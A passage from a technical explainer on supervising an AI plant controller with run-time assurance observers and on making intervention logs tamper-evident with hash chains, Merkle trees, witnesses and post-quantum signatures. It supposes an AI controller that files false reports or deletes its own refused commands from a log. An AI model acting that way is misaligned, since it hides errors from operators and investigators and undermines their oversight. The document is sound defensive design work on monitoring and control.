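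The tank has the same weakness. If dirt makes the valve take eight minutes to close instead of four, the level can rise 20 cm while the valve closes. An observer that accepts a reading of 2.35 m might not switch until the level is 2.40 m, and the tank could then reach 2.60 m. The owner should time the valve regularly and add a margin.

Jäger and colleagues then used a neural network, trained on a person's driving, as the main controller. In three runs on an urban test track, the backup intervened about once per run for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. This suggests that such an observer can supervise a learned controller without constantly intervening.

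A Simplex observer enforces only the limits that its designers gave it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters check for immediate dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. An AI could keep the tank between its limits all day and still leave too little liquid for the evening delivery.

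Designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. The robot's software returned control once the robot was close enough to the path. That suits a brief disturbance, but the AI may still be making false claims when the tank's level is normal. If a false report contributed to the switch, the backup should stay in control until a person has found the cause.

### Missed dangers and false trips

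A plant can trip when any one of its instruments detects a danger, or only when several agree. Engineers call this voting. Suppose each instrument misses 1 percent of dangers and falsely signals a trip in 2 percent of ordinary weeks. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Instruments that must call for a trip | Dangers missed | Weeks with a false trip | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
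| The only one | 1% | 2% | About one a year |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% | About two a year |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.04% | One in 48 years |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | One in 16 years |

With one-of-two voting, the system misses a danger only if both instruments miss it, so the miss rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. It trips falsely if either instrument does, so the false-trip rate is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes the wiring as two switches in series, either of which can break the circuit, and calls this the "safe" arrangement.

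One-of-two voting is the safe arrangement only if false trips do no harm. Suppose a real danger arises once in ten years, and one false trip in 10,000 causes an accident, for instance during the restart. With one-of-two voting, false trips would cause about 20 times as many accidents as missed dangers would. Two-of-three voting would miss three times as many dangers but cut total accidents to about a sixth.

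Ye (2020) notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires plant designers to specify a rate of false trips for each safety function, but that safety engineers are often preoccupied with a safety function's failure to act and unfamiliar with false trip rates.

Common causes also weaken the case for either arrangement. Hauge and colleagues proposed that, for oil and gas instruments, 15 percent of each instrument's misses have a shared cause. At that share, one-of-two voting misses 0.16 percent of dangers and two-of-three misses 0.17 percent, so one-of-two voting has almost no safety advantage to justify its extra false trips.

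### When danger is hard to recognise

The tank's observer only has to compare a number with a limit. A self-driving car's observer has to recognise a danger first. Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, a study from MIT and partners, argue that a monitor for such a car needs three properties:

- It must be *verifiable*, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove that it works.
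- It must be *honest*, meaning that it intervenes only when the car's planned action would be a safety risk.
- It must be *sound*, meaning that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

They conclude that an ordinary monitor can have any two of these but not all three. Automatic emergency braking is simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sound. A monitor that uses the car's full vision system could be honest and sound, but that system depends on large neural networks that nobody can verify. Simplex does not help, because its backup controller normally receives the same interpretation of the sensor data as the main one.

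Snow shows why the properties conflict. A laser scanner picks up reflections from snowflakes as well as obstacles. A simple monitor that brakes when 10 percent of the reflections are close will brake for snow on an empty road, but one that waits for 90 percent will miss a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow properly would make the monitor too complicated to verify.

Under the proposed solution, the main controller must submit a *certificate* to continue driving. The certificate contains the planned action and a selection of laser readings that show a clear path. Each sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic code that the controller cannot forge. The controller handles the difficult task of filtering out readings caused by snow, and the monitor only checks that the remaining readings cover the lane without large gaps.

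Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, using confetti as snow. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti. When they altered the controller so that it treated plastic cables as snow, the missing readings left gaps and the monitor rejected the certificate. The cables represented fallen branches. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231.

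The trial was small, and the method has limits. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss thin horizontal obstacles that lie between the scanner's rows. A second certificate, for lane markings, failed when the paint had faded. The method also relies on the sensors being correct, so a sensor that signs a wrong reading defeats the check.

For an AI that runs a plant, the idea is most useful where the evidence needs interpretation, such as camera images showing that nobody is near a machine. The AI would have to point to the evidence for each action, which would also make it easier to reject unsupported claims like those in Joo and Kim's runs. The signed readings would also need timestamps, or the AI could submit old ones. For the tank, a second gauge is simpler.

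### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its eight partner agencies gave plant owners fairly similar advice in December 2025. They warned that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggested using safety thresholds, output from alternative sensors, or changes of state to give a person a chance to intervene.

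They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance or safety must become before the plant switches back. Safety and emergency plans should cover the new ways the plant can fail and how staff would bypass or replace the AI.

The guidance leaves the thresholds to the owners, which is reasonable for a document that covers everything from dams to traffic lights. Returning to manual control may be difficult. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Conventional automation avoids this problem, so it is the better first fallback, provided the owner keeps it installed and maintained.

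### The observer as a second controller

An observer that can intervene is also a controller, and it can have faulty sensors and design errors of its own. It may cause an accident that the AI alone would not have caused.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how serious this objection is. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 157 people died. Boeing designed MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling, not to supervise another controller, but it had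 the power that an intervening observer would have.

Supporters of run-time assurance can answer that better design prevents this. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The F-16's ground-collision system had comparable protections from the start. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system does not act if a part it depends on has failed, because a bad navigation signal could make it fly an aircraft into the ground. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off.

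The designers also tried to avoid false interventions. They had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Being much simpler than the AI is a weak reason to trust the observer to intervene, because a simple rule can still fail when its sensor is wrong, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. An observer that only logs can reasonably rely on one gauge. One that can move a valve should have at least two gauges of different types, a limit on how far and how often it can act, and an off switch that people can reach and the AI cannot.

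The right default when the two gauges disagree depends on what happens if the observer does nothing and on whether stopping is safe. The revised MCAS turns off, because the pilots can fly without it. The tank's observer could instead close the inlet, since an unnecessary stop usually loses only some production.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

Suppose the tank supplies cooling water to a chemical reactor. If the observer closes the inlet at 2.5 m to prevent an overflow, the tank empties at 4 cm a minute and the reactor loses its cooling after about an hour, which is worse than an overflow. Aircraft are a more familiar example of systems that a shutdown can endanger, because they cannot stop in the air.

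Sha and colleagues designed their simple safety controller for systems that are not fail-safe. One of their demonstrations used an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it. They invited audiences to insert errors into the control software, and the safety controller took over when those errors threatened the rod's balance.

The observer needs a safe way to keep such plants operating. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aircraft that circles at a safe height and a spacecraft that moves into an orbit where it will not hit anything. The Boeing 777 has a complete second controller. Sha explains that its normal flight software is new and complicated, while the backup uses control rules from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the older rules can handle.

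The cooling tank could use a mechanical float valve, which opens the inlet as the level falls and closes it as the level rises. The valve would waste more water than the AI but would keep the reactor cool. The observer would switch to the float valve first and close the inlet only if the level kept rising. The observer would also need a lower limit, perhaps 1 m, at which operators start shutting down the reactor while 25 minutes of water remain.

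A backup that has to keep a plant running needs more care than one that only stops it. It must have its own power and sensors, and an AI with access to the engineering tools must not be able to change it. It can also fail unnoticed because it is normally idle. Letting the float valve run the tank for an hour each week would reveal a stuck float before the valve is needed and give the operators some practice without the AI.

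## How a record is made tamper-evident

After an overflow, an operator who ignored an alarm may want to delete it from the observer's record, and a manager who had a limit raised may want to backdate the change. An AI controller told to tidy up the log might delete its own refused commands. Investigators need to know whether the record has been altered.

No log is tamper-proof, because whoever holds the disk can destroy the log. Vendors sometimes use the term for protected logs anyway, as Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* does for the public logs of website certificates. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey explained in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can't prevent anyone from deleting an entry, but can ensure that someone notices, only if the log eventually reaches a trusted computer.

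| Protection | What it does | Example for the tank | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Makes alteration difficult | A locked cabinet around the observer's computer | Someone with the key gets in and may leave no trace |
| Write-once | Stores data on a medium that nobody can overwrite | A printer that puts each alarm on paper | Someone destroys the paper or swaps in a false copy |
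| Tamper-evident | Lets a checker detect an alteration afterwards | Fingerprints of the log that an outside party keeps | Nobody checks |

A plant can use all three methods. Tamper evidence matters most when the log's owner is also a suspect, because the owner can unlock the cabinet and reach the printer.

### Chaining the entries

Tamper-evident logs rely on a *hash*, a short fingerprint of data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether its input is one gauge reading or a year of them. Changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a person who hands over a file's hash on paper therefore cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

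In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*C(i) = H(C(i−1), X(i))*,

where *X(i)* is the new entry, *C(i)* its fingerprint and *H* the hash function. A toy version shows the effect. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the tank's level in centimetres and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The first calculation starts from zero.

| Time | True entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | Fingerprint |
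|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 200 | 6 | 200 | 6 |
| 14:10 | 210 | 58 | 200 | 48 |
| 14:20 | 220 | 44 | 220 | 71 |

An inspector who wrote down 44 at 14:20 will later find 71 and know that something has changed. A forger can easily defeat this toy hash by also changing the last reading to 193, which gives 44 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

But a hash function involves no secret, so an intruder who can write to the file can alter an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and leave a chain that is still consistent. Only the inspector's note would expose the change. A chain therefore needs either a secret that the intruder lacks or a copy of its latest fingerprint that the intruder cannot reach.

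### Changing the key after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey used a secret. They considered a logging machine that someone may eventually take over, and a trusted computer that it contacts only occasionally. The two begin with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine takes four steps:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key that it derives from the current secret key.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to the hash chain.
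3. It uses the secret key to calculate an authentication code for the new end of the chain. Nobody without the key can produce the right code.
4. It hashes the secret key to get the next one and erases the old one.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the new key does not reveal the old one. An intruder who takes over the tank's logging machine at 14:20 finds only the key for the next entry and cannot read or convincingly rewrite earlier entries. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check the whole log. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries *forward integrity*.

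Later entries have no such protection, because from 14:20 the intruder can make the machine write anything with valid codes. An intruder can also change an entry by arriving after the machine writes it but before the machine erases the key.

The scheme also depends on the machine erasing its keys. A backup containing Monday's key would let anyone who found it forge every entry since Monday. The trusted computer could forge the entire log, because it holds the first key. This is acceptable if the tank's owner worries only about the AI and keeps the trusted computer out of its reach, but the log gives no assurance to a regulator who distrusts the owner.

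The trusted computer does not have to be online. Schneier and Kelsey describe variants in which a courier carries the start-up messages on diskettes, or someone reads a 20-digit version of a hash over the telephone. Either variant would work for a plant that keeps its observer off all outside networks.

### From a chain to a tree

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) make the harsher assumption that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the first entry. Auditors can therefore demand that the keeper prove that a particular entry is in the log, and that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged.

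A hash chain can supply both proofs, but they are very long. To connect an entry from January with today's fingerprint, an auditor has to receive a hash for every entry in between. In a log of 80 million entries, that means 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

Crosby and Wallach's *history tree* shortens the proof to about 3 KB. It extends the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979 and which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose the tank's log has eight entries:

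| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | AI reports 2.00 m |
| 2 | 14:00 | Observer's gauge shows 2.00 m |
| 3 | 14:01 | AI reports that it has throttled the inlet |
| 4 | 14:10 | AI reports 2.00 m |
| 5 | 14:10 | Observer's gauge shows 2.10 m |
| 6 | 14:10 | Observer alerts the operators |
| 7 | 14:12 | An operator closes the inlet by hand |
| 8 | 14:13 | Observer's gauge shows 2.08 m |

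The tree has four rows, starting from the bottom:

- The first row has a hash of each entry, *h1* to *h8*.
- The second row has a hash of each pair: *h12* covers *h1* and *h2*, and *h34*, *h56* and *h78* follow the same pattern.
- The third row has *h1234*, which covers *h12* and *h34*, and *h5678*, which covers *h56* and *h78*.
- At the top is the *root*, which covers *h1234* and *h5678* and so depends on all eight entries.

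The keeper publishes the root with a *digital signature*. Only the holder of a private key can produce this signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Suppose an investigator has the signed root and wants to confirm that an operator closed the inlet by hand. The keeper sends entry 7 and three hashes: *h8*, *h56* and *h1234*. The investigator hashes entry 7 to get *h7*, combines it with *h8* to get *h78*, combines *h56* with *h78* to get *h5678*, and combines *h1234* with *h5678*. If the result equals the signed root, entry 7 is in the log with exactly that wording. The investigator does not need to see the other seven entries.

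Suppose an auditor last saw the log when it had six entries. In the layout that *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes, the root then covered *h1234* and *h56*. To prove that the current log extends the old one, the keeper sends *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. The auditor uses the first two to recalculate the old root, and all three to recalculate the new one. If someone had since deleted the alert in entry 6, *h56* would be different, and no set of hashes would give both roots.

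Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets whoever writes an entry mark it as important, and each hash further up records whether any entry below it is marked. The keeper of the tank's log could then list every marked override and prove that none is missing. The keeper could also delete old routine readings and prove that every marked override is still there. In one test, keeping only one server's entries, 1.92 percent of the total, reduced the file to 2.29 percent of its original size. The proof covers only marked entries, so if someone records an override as a routine reading, the keeper can delete it without breaking any rule.

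### What the tree costs

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype with four million real entries from their department's servers, which they replayed 20 times to make 80 million. One core of a 2.4 GHz processor added 1,750 entries a second and spent 83 percent of its time on signatures. They calculated that it could add 10,500 a second if other processors did the signing. The entries took up 14.0 GB and the tree another 13.6 GB.

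Proofs for entries chosen at random from the whole log averaged 3,100 bytes. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, which were in memory. When it had to find old entries on a disk, it produced only 32 a second, a rate that is usually enough for investigators.

At one entry a second, the tank's log grows by about 31.5 million entries a year. A tree that size has 25 levels below the root, since 2²⁵ is about 33.5 million. A proof needs one 32-byte hash for each level, or 800 bytes in total. Some layouts need up to twice as many hashes. A proof that one version of the log extends another needs at most 75 hashes, or 2,400 bytes. The tree adds just under two hashes per entry, or about 2 GB a year. The 2009 prototype would have processed a year's entries in five hours.

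A plain hash chain is enough for a small plant. If the tank's observer writes one entry a minute, a year's chain holds about 17 MB of hashes, and an auditor who receives the whole log anyway can check it easily. The tree is more useful when a log covers hundreds of instruments, or when an outsider should be able to check a single entry without receiving the rest.

Neither design detects tampering unless someone asks for proofs and checks them. Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of roots, but this works much better against repeated tampering than against a single act. If an auditor checks one root in 20, someone who tampers with one root has a 95 percent chance of escaping notice, while someone who tampers with 100 separate roots has a 0.6 percent chance.

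### One log, two histories

Suppose the company keeps two versions of the tank's log. One records that an operator closed the inlet at 14:12, and the other omits this entry. The company shows the first to its insurer and the second to the regulator. Both versions carry valid signatures, and in each one every new root extends the last, so the insurer's and the regulator's checks both pass.

The company can never merge the two versions, because each reader will accept only later roots that extend the one they already hold. It has to maintain both for as long as anyone reads them, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that a single comparison between readers would expose the conflict. Because it signed both roots, the company could explain the conflict only by saying that someone had taken over its system.

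But the insurer and the regulator may never compare roots. A *witness*, an outside party that keeps the latest root, makes the comparison unnecessary. It asks for an extension proof with each new root and signs the root only if the proof is correct. Readers accept only roots the witness has signed, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories. The witness receives only hashes, so it does not see the plant's data.

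A single witness could be dishonest, or offline when the log needs a signature. An owner can appoint several and require signatures from some of them. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, of whom *f* are dishonest, and readers require *k* signatures. Two conflicting histories need 2*k* signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one history and a dishonest one may sign both, so the most that the company can collect is *n* + *f*. A split is impossible if

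2*k* > *n* + *f*.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest arrangement that can cope with either one dishonest witness or one offline witness has four witnesses and requires three signatures. If only two signatures out of three are required, one dishonest witness can get two conflicting histories accepted by signing each alongside a different honest witness.

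The keeper can also get the same effect by printing the root in a newspaper, so that everyone sees the same one. Schneier and Kelsey suggest another way, in which several logging machines regularly enter one another's fingerprints in their own logs. The observers on five tanks could do this with almost no extra work, although it gives less assurance if one company controls all five.

A blockchain can also provide witnesses. Many computers, under different owners, keep copies of one log and agree on the order of its entries. A plant can publish the root of its own log there and keep the entries private. The root then has thousands of witnesses, but the plant pays fees and depends on a network whose rules it does not control. The plant still has to build its own log and prove that entries belong to that log. A blockchain is worth considering mainly when the parties cannot agree on a few witnesses.

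### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example is *Certificate Transparency*, which protects websites. A site proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Under this scheme, authorities enter certificates in public logs with the tree structure described above, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

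Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt run such logs. According to Certera, a certificate vendor, Google Chrome already warned users about unlogged certificates, and since 15 June 2026 its rules have required authorities to log every certificate they issue.

Each log still has a single keeper, who could in principle show different histories to different readers. Browsers, site owners and auditors all read these logs, so a keeper who did this would probably be caught when two readers compared the histories they were shown. A plant's log might have only three readers, so it needs appointed witnesses.

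Certificate Transparency has just moved to a new log design. Let's Encrypt announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) that it would stop writing to its original type of log on 30 November 2025 and shut those logs down by the end of February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists their replacements, Sycamore and Willow, which use a newer design called Static CT. This design stores the tree as fixed files that ordinary web caches can copy. In November 2025, DeBlasio said in *Discussion* (2025) that Chrome's team had become comfortable with relying on Static CT alone.

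Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that the first log of this type, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year to run. A plant's log has far fewer entries and readers than a log of the web's certificates, so computing costs should not be an obstacle.

At present, an authority signs each certificate separately and logs it in an additional step. *Merkle Tree Certificates* will combine these steps. The authority will put a batch of certificates in a tree and sign only the root. Proof that a certificate is in the tree will replace the separate signature, so an authority will not be able to issue a valid certificate without logging it. Ahmed's *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* describes a live test by Chrome and Cloudflare with about 1,000 certificates. Let's Encrypt plans a test service in late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027, according to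 Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026). Cloudflare is also setting up its own authority, which it announced in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026).

A plant could borrow this idea for changes that are not urgent. For example, the observer could accept a new alarm limit only with proof that the change is already in the log. At Taum Sauk, where nobody could explain when or why the backup probes had moved, a rule like this would have recorded the changes to the shutdown software, but not someone moving a probe by hand.

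### Losing the newest entries

The newest entries are the easiest to remove, because no outsider yet holds a root that covers them. Suppose the tank's logging machine sends a root to its witnesses every five minutes, most recently at 14:15. An intruder who takes over at 14:19 can delete the entries made since 14:15 and write different ones for those four minutes.

The remedy is to send roots more often. Schneier and Kelsey say designers can adjust the interval according to how often they expect someone to take over the machine. If the tank's logging machine sends a root every minute, and an extra one after each override, very little of the log is exposed at any time. A trip must not wait for a witness to reply, so the observer should close the inlet before sending the root.

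If the machine also changes the key after every entry and erases the old one, the intruder at 14:19 cannot write valid replacements for the deleted entries. But the intruder could still delete them and stop the machine, so that the log ends at 14:15 as if the power had failed. For this reason, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry before every normal shutdown and then erase its last key. A log without a closing entry ended abnormally, and someone should find out why.

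An observer that runs for years seldom shuts down, so it should also write an entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. A witness that is due to receive a root every minute can then raise an alarm after two or three minutes without one. Operators can't tell from the alarm whether the cause is an intruder or a power failure, but they need to know about either.

An intruder might also delete the whole log and say that it never existed. Schneier and Kelsey's machine therefore registers each log with the trusted computer when the log is started. If the machine receives no valid reply in time, it records this in the log and closes it. Because the trusted computer knows which logs were registered, it can treat a missing one as suspicious even if someone offers an explanation.

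### Keys in hardware

An intruder who copies the logging machine's signing key can sign false roots from anywhere, even after the owner has cleaned the machine. A secure chip prevents copying because it creates the key internally and has no command to export it. The chip signs the roots that the machine sends it, so an intruder who controls the machine can still get false roots signed, but only until the owner locks them out.

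Some chips also have a counter that can only go up. If the chip includes the next number in every signature, a keeper who maintains two histories has to divide the numbers between them, so a reader of either history will see gaps.

A chip can also provide *attestation*. When the machine starts, the chip records and signs hashes of the software the machine loads. An outsider can compare these with the hashes of the approved software to tell whether someone has replaced the logging program. Attestation does not reveal flaws in the approved program, and a check made only at start-up will miss an intruder who takes control later.

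Such a chip protects well against an AI controller or a distant intruder, because neither can open the cabinet. It protects less well against the plant's owner, who can open the cabinet and may have the chip on site for 20 years. Crosby and Wallach note that such a system's security depends on the hardware withstanding someone with complete physical access, whereas their proofs need only an honest auditor and sound cryptography. A witness is therefore the better protection against a dishonest owner. A chip is still useful for forward integrity, because a key inside it cannot end up in a backup.

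### Preparing for new signature algorithms

A plant may need its log for decades, and some cryptography does not stay secure that long. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used the hash function SHA-1, and eight years later researchers demonstrated a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

Signatures are now the more urgent problem. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the *post-quantum* standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that two days before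 the announcement, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms but gave no dates.

Someone who breaks the algorithm that signs the tank's log can sign a false root and date it 2026, but they cannot change the entries under a root that witnesses already hold, because those depend on the hash function. The owner and the witnesses should therefore sign the current root with a new algorithm before the old one fails. One new signature protects every earlier entry, since the root covers them all. After that, readers should reject any root that carries only an old signature, unless a witness held it before the change.

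Replacing the hash function takes more work. The owner has to build a new tree from the original entries and have the witnesses sign its root while the old hashes are still reliable. Building the tree for a year of the tank's entries would take about 14 minutes at the prototype's top speed of 38,000 entries a second. Deleted entries can't be rehashed, so an owner who expects to change hash functions should keep entries longer.

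Schneier and Kelsey's scheme has a different weak point. Its logging machine normally sends the first secret key to the trusted computer under public-key encryption. Someone who recorded that message in 2026 and broke the encryption in 2036 could calculate every later key. Technicians can prevent this by delivering the first key by hand when they install the machine.

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. The table uses sizes from Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* and assumes that the tank's log signs one root a minute.

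| Algorithm | Basis | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (current type) | Elliptic curves | 64 | 34 MB |
| LMS, one common variant | Hash functions | 1,112 | 0.58 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | 2,420 | 1.27 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 7,856 | 4.13 GB |

Any of these would fit on a cheap disk. An LMS key of this variant can sign about a million roots, which would last two years. LMS looks attractive but needs careful handling, because reusing part of a key makes forgery possible. This could happen if the machine's count of used parts is wrong, for example after it is restored from a backup.

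ML-DSA is the usual choice, but recent results are reasons not to depend on it alone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind it. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. HAWK, a newer lattice scheme and a candidate for a future standard, fared worse. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens it.

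Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel advises organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. A log could combine ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions that the log needs anyway. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA. The tank's machine could sign every root with ML-DSA and one root a day with SLH-DSA as well, which would add only 2.9 MB a year. If ML-DSA then failed, at most a day's entries would lack a sound signature.

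The National Security Agency (NSA) requires US national security systems to use ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, and to hash with SHA-384 or SHA-512, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. With SHA-384, the tank's 25-hash proof would grow from 800 to 1,200 bytes.

The hardware is harder to change than the log. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December that the algorithms built into secure chips and firmware checks "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". An observer with such a chip could be stuck with an old signature algorithm for as long as the observer runs. The firmware check is the more serious problem, because someone who can forge the manufacturer's signature can install their own logging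 program.

Eurasia Review's opinion article *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* argues that buyers of long-lived equipment should require in the contract a tested and costed plan for changing its cryptography. An observer's supplier could demonstrate the change on a spare unit before delivery. If an existing device's algorithm is fixed, its owner can pass the device's roots to a second computer that adds a post-quantum signature. The second signature protects entries from the moment it is added, provided nobody can interfere with the connection between the two machines.

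## What a record of interventions must contain and what it can prove

Suppose the tank overflows and investigators check the observer's log. Every hash matches, and the witnesses hold the same root. This proves that nobody has changed the entries since the witnesses signed, but the log may still omit events, contain wrong readings, or lack information the investigators need.

| Property | How the tank's log could lack it | Main protection |
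|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | A manager deletes the 14:10 alert a week later | Hashes, signatures and witnesses |
| Complete | An operator closes the inlet by hand and no device reports it | Numbering, regular entries and comparison with other records |
| True when written | The log shows 2.00 m because the gauge has jammed | Good sensors, tested software and readings signed at the gauge |
| Sufficient for the question | The log shows that an alarm sounded, but not whether anyone could have reached the valve | Deciding in advance which questions the log has to answer |

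### Finding missing entries

Cryptography secures the first property and helps with the second, because nobody can remove a numbered entry unnoticed. But a logging machine numbers only the entries that reach it. If someone unplugs the cable from the operators' panel, the log can run from 1 to 1,000 without a gap and still omit the operators' overrides.

It is therefore better for each source to number its own messages. If the log holds the AI's commands 41, 42 and 44, command 43 was lost before it reached the log. Sending messages at regular intervals makes it possible to detect when a source has stopped working. The gauge should supply 60 readings an hour, so 57 means three are missing. The panel may have nothing to report for days, so it should send a *heartbeat*, a message every minute that shows only that it is still connected.

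An auditor can also find gaps in a log by looking for entries that other entries imply. Every command from the AI should be followed by an acceptance or a refusal, every alert by an acknowledgement, and every override by an entry that returns the valve to the AI. Measurements can also reveal actions that no device reported. If the level starts to fall by 4 cm a minute and the log contains no command to close the inlet, someone may have closed it by hand. But an unlogged action leaves no trace if it changes no reading and no other entry implies it, so an auditor cannot prove that a log is complete.

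A single reading can be incomplete too. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that read 3,413 public web addresses and stored a hash of each response. It excluded 82 addresses because the readings might have been partial. For 74 of them, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its program would read. The hash of a truncated response is valid, but it covers only the part the program read. Similarly, if the tank's log stores an average for each minute, it should also store how many readings went into it.

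### An observer that would have logged a bad day as a good one

The observer's own software can write a false entry, and a hash chain will then preserve the error. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, gives an unusually frank account of how this happens. Wu built an observer to check the written output of an LLM agent system once a day, and recorded ten silent failures of the observer itself. Four of them affected its records:

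| Fault | Effect on the record | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The observer recognised three codes for a failed job, but the jobs had come to use others | A day on which every job failed to process its data would have gone down as free of anomalies | Unnoticed until an audit in August 2026 |
| The observer's tests ran on the live computer | Invented failures entered the real history about three times a day | About two months |
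| The observer looked for its list of jobs in the wrong place | It checked three disabled jobs and logged each daily run as successful | Five days |
| The program ignored an error when it could not save the daily report | It would have logged "ok" on a day when the report was lost | Unnoticed until an audit |

The fault with the failure codes is the most instructive. When it occurred, a separate watchdog program would have raised an alarm while the observer's permanent record showed nothing wrong. Wu fixed it with an automatic check that the codes the jobs write match the codes the observer reads. The observer could also log any unrecognized code as an anomaly. For example, if the tank's gauge sends such a code, the entry should read "unknown", not "normal".

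Signatures would not have kept out the invented failures either, because the observer's own program wrote them on its own computer and would have signed them with its valid key.

Wu reports that the observer's ordinary operation caught none of the ten faults. People found them by auditing the code, tracing data or reading the observer's output sceptically. An early draft of the paper listed only eight, and Wu found the other two by comparing that list with the software's change history, the same kind of cross-check a plant's auditor would make.

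Wu also shows how to report a period without alarms. The observer flagged nothing in 12 days of live operation. Wu had fixed the rules of analysis beforehand, and they did not allow this to count as 100 percent precision, because precision cannot be calculated without alarms. Wu had planned for 14 days, but the rules excluded one, and another was lost because someone had shut down the computer. The watchdog ran on the same computer and stopped with it, so a heartbeat is useful only if a different machine monitors it.

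This is one person's account of one system, which checks text rather than equipment. Wu built the observer with help from an AI model, Claude, and the two also judged its performance. The figures don't show how often an observer in a plant would fail, but any of the four faults in the table could easily occur there.

As a simple precaution, staff could test the log once a month with a known event. They could send the observer a report of 2.00 m when the level is 2.10 m and check that the alert appears in the log, marked as a test. Wu did something similar by switching off each detection rule in turn and confirming that the observer then missed an example it had previously caught.

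### Signing readings at the gauge

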